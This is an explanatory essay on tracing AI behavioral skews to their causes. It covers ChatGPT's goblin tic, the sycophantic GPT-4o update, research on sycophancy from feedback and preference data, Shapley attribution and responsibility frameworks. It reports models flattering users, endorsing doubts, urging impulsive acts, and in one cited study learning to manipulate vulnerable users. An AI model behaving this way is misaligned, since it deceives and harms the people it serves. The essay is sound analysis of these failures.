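After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increases did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI investigated again.

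Most of them came from one setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt that told the model to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing mentions by responses for Nerdy and for everything else gives

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere.

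OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a general internet fashion for goblins, which would have spread more evenly. But the cause could still be the user mix, since people who like fantasy games may be more likely both to pick the Nerdy personality and to ask about goblins. It could also be the serving layer, if the Nerdy prompt would bring out goblins in any model. Or training might have taught this model the habit. Logs sorted by personality can't separate these explanations, because every Nerdy response combines the same kind of user, the same prompt and the same weights.

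Evidence from training shows that the tastes of people who chose the Nerdy personality were not the whole cause of the goblins in the models' answers. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that models had written during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses reward signals. Codex compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Users' tastes cannot explain this difference in scores, because nobody chooses a personality during training and the compared answers responded to the same task. Those tastes may still have increased mentions of goblins in live traffic.

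OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the differences. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring the creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favor the creatures only about 1.3% of the time. Answers with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again. Either way, training would have made goblins more common, because it reinforces all the words in a high-scoring answer.

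OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why goblins also appeared without the prompt, the company tracked mentions of them during training with and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. They may still have been much more common with the prompt, since a rise from 100 to 200 is proportionally the same as a rise from 1 to 2. But the growth without the prompt suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it.

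The skew could then pass to the next model, because OpenAI reuses some of the answers that models write in training as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a new model learns to imitate example answers. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

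GPT-5.5 is the strongest evidence for a retraining loop. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, as expected if Nerdy was responsible for many of them. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. GPT-5.5 was never offered with the Nerdy personality, so neither the Nerdy prompt nor the people who chose it can have produced its goblin mentions.

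OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, so some of GPT-5.5's goblin mentions could have come from elsewhere, such as another reward signal that favored whimsy. The fix won't show whether they did, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If the next model doesn't mention goblins, either change could be the reason.

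OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the creatures and published a command that removes it. Anyone can therefore test one part of the account by running the same tasks with and without the instruction. The runs without it show how many goblins GPT-5.5's weights produce when the prompt doesn't suppress them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious skew but published much less evidence about its cause. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the old version the next day.

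The skew appeared with one version and ended when OpenAI withdrew that version, all within a week. The mix of users can hardly have changed enough in that time to explain it, so the update as a whole was almost certainly the cause, though it is harder to say which part. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

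Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but their effects can add up. Suppose the old rewards score a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The candid reply still scores 0.6 higher with any one change, but the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher with all three.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure things like thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If thumbs ratings had pushed the model toward flattery, the flattery would have counted as an improvement in the test. Users of Claude likewise gave more thumbs up than average to conversations that researchers had flagged as potentially disempowering. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly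 off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its launch process and launched the model based on users' positive response.

OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Later experiments with memory profiles make a broad effect more plausible, although they tested other models. OpenAI could easily have measured memory's role by running the new weights with memory switched off.

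OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an ablation. The most useful ablation would have repeated the update from the same starting model without the thumbs signal. If the resulting model were just as sycophantic, the signal would not have been necessary for the skew. Another run could have kept the thumbs signal and restored the primary reward to its old strength. That would help show whether the ratings taught flattery or mainly diluted the primary reward that opposed it. A company would have to clean or drop the ratings in the first case but could reweight them in the second.

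### Learning from users' reactions

How much human feedback favors agreement depends on who gives it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies from three public datasets where people had picked the best of several answers. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

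Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters still favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. These figures weaken the idea that people generally reward flattery, but they don't settle the GPT-4o case, because none of the datasets consists of thumbs ratings from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes.

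An average can also hide a small but important group of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. In logs from such a model, the bad behavior would be concentrated in conversations with one kind of user, and an analyst might blame those users for behavior that came from training.

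Newer methods learn from what users write, with no ratings at all. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and ask how likely each word of its earlier reply would have been if the model had known what was coming. For the word or word piece $y_i$ in a reply to conversation *x*, with *o* as the user's next message, the training signal is

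$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where π is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that point. If the user asks for a more formal version of an email, "Hey" becomes less likely in hindsight, so its signal is negative and training makes it rarer. If the user changes the subject, the signals are close to zero.

After training on 14,000 real conversations that contained feedback, the model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a rival's. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method does not distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. Their main benchmarks cover instruction following, math, writing and knowledge, so they do not measure whether a user who insists on something false makes the model more sycophantic.

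The method makes attribution easier in one way, because a company could save the signal from every message and later look up which messages had made a word more likely. But the method can update a model after each message, which leaves no separate versions to compare unless the company saves copies along the way.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses the problem behind the goblins' spread. It proposes a way for a model to learn from logged user messages while limiting each change to the conditions the feedback supports.

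### Do users' ideas narrow after a new release?

A retraining loop might change what users think as well as what the model writes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory with one model and many users, each of whom also gathers evidence independently. The model learns from the users' beliefs and the users learn from the model, without noticing that what it tells them partly reflects their own opinions.

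The outcome depends on how much the model and its users trust each other. The key quantity is the number of users times the weight the model gives each user's belief times the weight each user gives the model's. If this product is more than one, everyone grows confident in something false; otherwise, they converge on the truth. With 100 users, weights just above a tenth are enough for the group to go wrong. As with the retrained predictions that settle at a stable point, the result depends on whether an effect shrinks or grows each time it goes around the loop. The theory leaves out fact-checking and the model's own sources of knowledge, which would pull people back toward the truth.

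Qiu and colleagues looked for such a loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. A language model extracted the concepts in each conversation, and the team arranged them in a tree, from general topics down to specific ones. The team counted users' messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random from them usually shared little beyond the tree's most general branches. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

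The team then tested for a *kink*, a sudden change in the slope of a trend, on the dates when the website switched to a new GPT version. Most other influences, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, change gradually and should not bend the trend on a single day. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches the team could test. The trend over the whole period was less clear, since diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

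A kink in the total could come from a change in who was using the site. To account for this, Qiu and colleagues compared each of the most active 1% of users with themselves, using regressions that controlled for time, language and other traits. The estimates for all six measures of diversity were negative, but one was almost exactly zero and only two were statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.03. Neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07.

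Even an unmistakable kink would not prove that training on user data had caused it. A new version can differ from the old one in style, skill and readiness to refuse, and any of these might change what people write about, even if the new version had learned nothing from users. OpenAI may not have trained on these particular conversations either, so the argument assumes that they resemble ChatGPT use in general. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every other cause of the drop in diversity, and they call for randomized experiments. The most direct experiment would be to train two versions that differ only in whether recent user data went into them, then randomly assign people to one or the other.

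### Working back from the skew to its source

A company can trace a skew further than outsiders can because it has its old versions, reward signals and training data. It can find the version where the skew first appeared, compare how the reward signals score the behavior, and search the training data. It can then retrain from the same starting point without the suspect signal.

Finding when a skew began means giving identical prompts to every saved version of the model, including those saved between training stages. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 saved versions from five families of open models. Some were base models, which had only been pretrained. Every base model already leaned toward B when a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They also gave a professor's claim more weight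 than an unreliable stranger's.

The tendency to back down when users object appeared later. Base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally confident. A company could therefore find two different dates for when its model became sycophantic, depending on which behavior it tested.

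Counting changed answers can also give the wrong date for a skew. Yao and colleagues measure how far a claim moves a model's preference, in log-odds, separately from how strong the preference was. Suppose a base model prefers the right answer by 1 unit and a user's claim takes away 2, so the answer changes. If a later version prefers the right answer by 5 units and the claim takes away 3, the answer stays the same, although the claim had more influence. Post-training greatly strengthened the models' preferences, so a test that counts only changed answers can miss a growing response to users.

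Once the company knows the stage, it can check which reward signals favored the behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training at first moves a model toward whichever of its existing replies, agreeing or not, earn the higher average reward. For any behavior that a reply either has or lacks, the initial push is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

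where *p* is the share of replies with the behavior and Δ is the gap in average reward. A rare habit therefore spreads slowly at first, even when the reward strongly favors it, which may be why the early goblins looked harmless. OpenAI's goblin audit estimated the sign of Δ for one reward signal. A company should do this for each signal separately, because a total score can hide a signal that favors the behavior behind others that oppose it.

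Searching the training data works well when the behavior has a recognizable form, like the word "goblin", but can fail completely when it doesn't. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly and challenged its answers in 11 different ways. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave in 12% of the time. This rose to 32% after the next stage, direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies and trains the model to make the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely.

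Nothing in the pairs looked sycophantic. Only 11 examples, or 0.004% of the data, involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't wrongly back down in any of them. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was chosen just 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues then used a leading method for tracing behavior to training examples to find and remove the 60,000 most suspect pairs, but the retrained model was still about as sycophantic.

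Retraining on different versions of the data revealed a source of sycophancy that the search had missed. In nearly half the pairs, the chosen reply came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected reply from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. A copy of OLMo trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When the team swapped the labels, so that training favored the tiny model's replies, the rate was 0.6%. The prompts and replies were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from which model's writing the training favored. The sycophancy was apparently spread so thinly across the pairs that it couldn't be detected in any single one.

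The team trained 15 more models on replies from other pairs of teachers. The larger the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in, the more the student gave in, and this ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation among students. But both teachers in a pair always came from the same model family, and the more sycophantic one was often also the larger, so something else about how large models write could account for part of the effect.

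Retraining can isolate the effect of a reward signal in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one small Llama model 40 times, changing only the written criteria that an AI judge used to score its replies. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they wrote one set of criteria that emphasized the value and another that suppressed it. None of the instructions for writing the criteria mentioned sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

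For all 20 values, the model trained under the emphasizing criteria agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The rates averaged 39.9% and 36.9%, and the gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000. Training with a neutral judge gave 37.9%, so emphasizing a value added only about 2 points to the rate from ordinary training. The team had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that a judge's criteria can cause this skew, but not how often they do so in commercial models, which are far larger than the ones in either study.

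A company that tries this on its own model needs several runs of each kind, because two models trained on identical data can differ by chance. It also has to keep the amount of training equal across runs. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 randomly chosen pairs to reproduce OLMo's full level of sycophancy, so a large enough cut to the data would have reduced it whichever pairs they removed. The fair comparison is with a run that drops the same number of pairs at random, or one that replaces the suspect pairs with others.

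## Dividing a skew among causes that act together

Removing one cause in an experiment shows how much of the skew depended on it. When causes act together, the effects measured this way can add up to more than the whole skew, so the share due to any one cause, such as users, may have no single value.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured joint causes of this kind in eleven commercial models. Each model judged 240 short moral stories, read one line from a user, and gave its verdict again. The control was identical except that it left out the user's line. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. Deleting the user's line removes the whole effect, and so does switching to Claude Opus 5, which showed no increase. By this test, the user and the model each account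 for all 38 points.

The same change in user behavior can have opposite effects on different models. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without stating an opinion, GPT-5 mini moved only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 21.7 points, compared with 13.1 when the user stated an opinion. If users questioned answers instead of stating opinions, GPT-5 mini would look much less sycophantic and Haiku 4.5 would look more sycophantic.

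A joint cause can also matter less than it seems. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of chats where people pushed back and 9% where they didn't. People pushed back in 21% of relationship chats, compared with 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship chats. If pushback adds 9 percentage points there too, the extra pushback accounts for only about half a percentage point of that 25%. Claude may also cause some of the pushback, since people object when they dislike its assessment.

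### Three causes and eight rates

Suppose a classifier flags 4% of a chatbot's chats as sycophantic in January and 14% in December. Three things changed in between. The company released a new model (M), new users arrived (U), and a memory feature began feeding earlier chats into later ones, creating an interaction loop (L). The company can test every combination by giving old and new users each model, with memory on and off.

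| Changes present | Flagged rate | Rise since January |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0 |
| M | 6% | 2 |
| U | 5% | 1 |
| L | 4% | 0 |
| M and U | 9% | 5 |
| M and L | 8% | 4 |
| U and L | 6% | 2 |
| M, U and L | 14% | 10 |

Adding each change alone to the January system raises the rate by 2, 1 and 0 points, for a total of 3. Removing each one alone from the December system lowers the rate by 8, 6 and 5 points, for a total of 19. Neither total equals the 10-point rise because the changes amplify one another. For example, the memory feature has no effect by itself, but switching it off in December would lower the rate by 5 points, half of the rise.

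The table also shows that interactions make up 7 of the 10 points. M and U together add 5 points, 2 more than the 3 they add separately. The same subtraction gives 2 points for M with L and 1 point for U with L. The other 2 points appear only when all three changes are present.

### The Shapley value

An analyst who wants shares that sum to 10 can add the changes one at a time and credit each with the increase it brings. The credit then depends on the order:

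| Order | M | U | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, U, L | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| M, L, U | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| U, M, L | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| U, L, M | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| L, M, U | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| L, U, M | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.67 | 3.17 | 2.17 |

The last row is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of cooperating players. For cause *i* among a set *N* of *n* causes, it is

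$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *v*(*S*) is the rise when only the causes in *S* are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those causes come before *i*.

The same numbers come from adding each cause's effect alone to an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. For M, that is 2 + 1 + 1 + 2/3. With only two causes, this is how Kitagawa splits the interaction between mix and rate.

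*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) lists four conditions that only this formula meets. The shares sum to the total, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, and two causes that always make the same difference get the same share. If an analyst adds two outcomes together, each cause's share of the combined outcome is the sum of its shares of the two. But the equal split of interactions is a convention, and no further test of the chatbot could show it to be right or wrong.

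Each calculation suits a different purpose. A company deciding in January whether to release the new model needs the effect of adding it alone, which is 2 points. A company choosing one change to undo in December needs the removal figures, which show that withdrawing the model would lower the rate most. Those figures apply only to the first repair. Once the old model is back, the rate is 6%, and returning to the old user mix would lower it by 2 points instead of the 6 it would have removed as the first repair. The Shapley value doesn't predict the result of either decision, but it is suitable for dividing up the whole rise, such as when three teams must split the cost of repairs.

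### Dividing changes in real data

Logs usually contain only two of the eight rates, the one before and the one after. An analyst who can't run the other combinations has to estimate them, which requires a causal graph.

Budhathoki and colleagues did this for the income gap between men and women in 30,718 US census records from 1994. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income, which is recorded only as above or below $50,000 a year. They swapped one mechanism at a time, for example giving women men's distribution of occupations at each level of education, and averaged the effect of each swap over the orders in which the swaps could be made. The difference in occupation given education contributed most to the gap. The contributions from education and from income given education and occupation were close to zero.

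*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) applies the same graph to hourly wages in 2015 and finds a different main driver. Women earned $7.91 an hour less than men on average, and most of that gap came from differences in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation. Women's education narrowed the gap, while their occupations widened it by slightly more. The studies differ in year, sample, outcome and estimation method, so their results don't contradict each other. But they show that a cause's share depends on how the gap is measured, so a chatbot's skew could also divide differently if the analyst counted users instead of chats.

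The method also works for changes in a model's accuracy. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at Midwestern hospitals and tested it in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age was part of the problem. The model's prediction error was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the Shapley calculation attributed 0.0108 of the increase (29.5%) to the difference in age. When they retrained the model with more older patients, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The two percentages need not match, because retraining changes the model as well as the ages in its data, but a manager could easily mistake the share attributed to age for a forecast of how much retraining would narrow the gap.

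Companies apply the same idea to business figures. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to any metric and uses it to make five existing fault-locating systems more accurate.

### Objections to the average

The Shapley value averages over every order, including orders that could not have happened. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues object to this in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), which analyzes online sales. Revenue is the number of units sold times their average price, and price affects how many units sell. Their method changes the price first and credits units sold only with what the price doesn't explain. In simulations where price and demand both changed, their method came closer to the true contributions than the Shapley value did. But the true contributions were defined by the same causal order as their method, so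 the simulations mainly show that the two methods measure different things.

An effect of price on sales also doesn't show whether the price or shoppers' habits changed first. The objection is stronger when one change causes another. If the new model attracted the new users, releasing it added 5 points, not 2.

Some combinations of causes may not exist. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which only people with bad credit can fail a credit check. A causal version of the Shapley method needed a result for someone with good credit and a failed check, so it could not give a value to any of the three causes for one of the two people in the example. A chatbot has the same problem if its memory feature works only with the new model, because nobody can then measure the effect of memory alone.

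The shares also depend on what counts as one cause. Most Shapley methods for groups treat each group as a single player, according to *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025). If the company counts its model and memory feature as one cause, "the product", the users' share rises from 3.17 points to 3.5, although neither the chatbot nor its users have changed.

Other critics question the four conditions themselves. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that the conditions were made for cooperative games and finds only two of them clearly desirable for measuring what is responsible for a database's answer. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that fixing the method's mathematical problems introduces further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. Anyone using the formula to divide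 a skew still needs to know how the causes work.

A medical example shows how much the division depends on the rule used. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use published lung cancer rates of 0.12% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos, and 4.51% for people with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and the groups differ in no other way, about 85% of the cancers in the last group would not have occurred without smoking, and about 79% without asbestos.

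Luo and colleagues compare four rules for dividing these cancers among their causes. If the split is equal wherever both exposures play a part, smoking's share is 52% and asbestos's is 46%, the same as their Shapley values, and the rest goes to background risk. Smoking's share ranges from 33% to 62% across the four rules. All four use the same data, so the choice among them has to rest on other grounds, including moral and legal ones.

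### Where the clock starts

Dividing a skew among its causes accounts only for the change since a chosen date. It leaves out the 4% of chats that were already sycophantic in January, though an earlier feedback loop may have produced some of them.

The start date can also move credit from one cause to another. Suppose the company trained the new model on thumbs ratings from the previous year, and that without those ratings the model would have behaved like the old one. If we count from January, after the company collected the ratings, the new model gets 4.67 points. If we count from before it collected them, those points go to the retraining loop that the ratings fed. That loop and the memory loop then account for 6.83 of the 10 points, and the model has no separate share. ChatGPT's goblins are a real example. If we count from the launch of GPT-5.5, they came from its weights, but if we count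 from before the Nerdy reward, much of the credit probably goes to the reward and the reuse of its outputs.

Users' habits also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more explicit instructions. A rise that seems to come from new users may therefore come partly from existing users who have learned new habits. But a new model can disrupt those habits. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording about as much as typical new users do, so some of what an analyst labels U may be a response to M.

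An analyst can treat a cause at each point in time as a separate cause, as *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) does, instead of lumping its whole history together. But three causes over 12 months become 36, with about 69 billion possible combinations, so the analyst has to approximate the calculation. The analyst also still has to choose a month to start from.

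The best starting date depends on the decision under review. For a release, it should be just before the release, and for a policy of training on users' ratings, it should be before the company collected any of them.

### How to report a division

A report should state the starting date and exactly what it compares. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a shift in behavior by a reference model, an updated model, a metric and a threshold for how large a change must be to count. For a deployed system, the report should also specify the users and serving layer on each side of the comparison. It should report the interaction between causes separately before dividing it among them, so that readers can divide it by a different rule.

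It should also give the uncertainty. If the company tests 1,000 independent chats in each of the eight combinations, each Shapley value has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. The model's lead over the users is 1.5 points, with a margin of about 1.5, so even 8,000 chats would barely establish which of the two has the larger share. More chats would narrow these margins but not the range across orders, which is 2 to 8 points for the model. They also wouldn't correct a wrong causal graph, which matters when the analyst has to estimate some combinations.

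For the chatbot, a report could read:

> From January to December, the share of chats flagged as sycophantic rose from 4% to 14%. The company tested the January and December models, user groups and memory settings in all eight combinations, with 1,000 chats in each. Alone, the new model adds 2 points, the new users add 1 and memory adds 0. The other 7 points appear only when two or more of the changes are present. Undoing just the model change would lower the rate by 8 points, just the user change by 6, and just the memory change by 5. Splitting each interaction equally among the changes involved attributes 4.7 points to the model, 3.2 to users and 2.2 to memory, each with a margin of error of about 1.2. The new model's training data include users' ratings from before January, and the company has not tested the ratings' effect.

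## Who is responsible for the skew

Finding the cause of a skew doesn't settle who should answer for it. If a customer tells a pharmacy's chatbot that antibiotics cure colds and the chatbot agrees, the customer's remark helped cause the wrong answer, but hardly anyone would blame the customer. A party can also be answerable for a skew it didn't cause. For example, a hospital that buys a skewed triage program has to explain the program's decisions to patients from the first day of use.

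Being responsible for a skew can mean having to explain it, fix it, pay for the harm or accept blame. These duties don't always fall on the same party.

### Grounds for holding someone responsible

Philosophers and lawyers commonly give five reasons for holding a party responsible for a harm: it contributed to the harm, it had control over what happened, it foresaw the harm or should have, it benefits from the activity, or it can prevent a repeat at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the last reason in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the law should generally make whoever could avoid accidents most cheaply pay for them.

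Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot often agrees with customers' mistakes about medicines. A developer trained the model partly on users' ratings bought from a data supplier. The pharmacy, as the deployer, used the system prompt to instruct the chatbot to keep customers happy.

| Ground | Developer | Deployer | User | Data supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Rewarded agreement in training | Asked for happy customers | Stated the mistake | Sold ratings that favored agreement |
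| Control | Weights, reward signals, choice of data | System prompt, filters, choice of model | Their own messages | How it chose and instructed raters |
| Foresight | Should know that ratings can reward flattery | Knows that customers will ask about medicines | Little | Little, unless it knows how the developer will use the data |
| Benefit | Fees | Sales and lower staff costs | Free advice | The sale price |
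| Cheapest repair | Retraining, which helps every deployer | Editing the prompt, which helps this shop | Asking a pharmacist | Describing the raters to buyers |

Experiments can help most with the first and last rows. If the chatbot agrees with 20% of mistakes, and deleting the line about happy customers cuts that to 4%, the pharmacy can fix most of the problem in an afternoon by deleting the line. If the figure only falls to 18%, the developer has to fix the problem. Experiments can't show how much benefit should count compared with foresight.

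A user can be more responsible than others involved. Someone who spends an evening baiting a chatbot into hateful posts, then publishes the results, has control and foresight and may enjoy the attention. The developer can still be responsible for releasing a bot that can be so easily prompted to write them.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Responsibility is therefore not a fixed quantity that the parties divide among themselves. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, published in 2004, define a degree of responsibility that reflects this. They begin with the ordinary counterfactual test, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, that test finds no causes at all, because no single vote made a difference. Chockler and Halpern instead ask how many other things would have to change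 before a given vote became decisive. If the smallest such number is *N*, the degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5, before one person's vote decided the result. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. In an actual 6–5 election, each majority vote is already decisive, so those six voters each have a degree of 1 and the losing voters have a degree of 0. If the vote is 1001–0, each voter's degree falls to 1/501.

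Unlike Shapley shares, degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they don't behave like probabilities either, although each lies between 0 and 1.

The definition accounts for the common intuition that each user bears little responsibility for a skew caused by user feedback. Suppose ten million people rate a chatbot's replies, and flattering replies win by a margin of one million. About half a million people would have to change their ratings before any one rating could change the result, so each person in the majority has a degree of responsibility of about 1/500,000. If the model wouldn't have become flattering without the ratings, the manager who approved them as a reward signal has a degree of responsibility of 1.

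A skew is a matter of size, however, and the definition needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Someone has to draw a line. In the earlier example of a chatbot whose flagged rate rose from 4% to 14%, a new model, new users and a memory feature all contributed. Their degrees of responsibility depend on which line the rate has crossed:

| Outcome to explain | Model | Users | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
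| Rate above 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate above 8.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rate above 7% | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the line at 10%, undoing any one change brings the rate below it. With the line at 8.5%, memory is never decisive, because switching it off leaves the rate at 9%, and undoing either of the other changes brings the rate below the line whether memory is on or off. With the line at 7%, going back to the old users leaves the rate at 8%, and switching memory off as well brings it below the line. The new users are therefore decisive only if memory is off, and memory is decisive once the old users are back. As the line moves down, memory's degree of responsibility goes from 1 to 0 and then up to 1/2, though the chatbot stays the same. A regulator who used this measure would have to fix the line in advance.

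Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately from responsibility, because blame depends on what a person knew. A person's degree of blame is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they consider possible. In one example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

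Chockler and Halpern note that a legal argument may depend on what a person should have known. Suppose a company believes that a new model has a 5% chance of being decisive in pushing flattery past an acceptable level. Judged by the company's own beliefs, its degree of blame is 0.05. But if the company should have run a routine test that would have raised that estimate to 90%, its degree of blame is 0.9, even if it skipped the test.

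Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the other options a person had. Both matter for moral judgment. A company that knowingly trains for flattery to keep users online deserves harsher criticism than one that trains for it by accident, even if their degrees of responsibility are equal.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In a large organization, it can be hard to find anyone who meets the usual conditions for blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of *many hands* in 1980, writing about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Several people and organizations contributed to the accidents through faulty code, poor testing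 and inadequate responses to early reports. She also described habits that make the problem worse, such as treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer and selling software while disclaiming liability for it.

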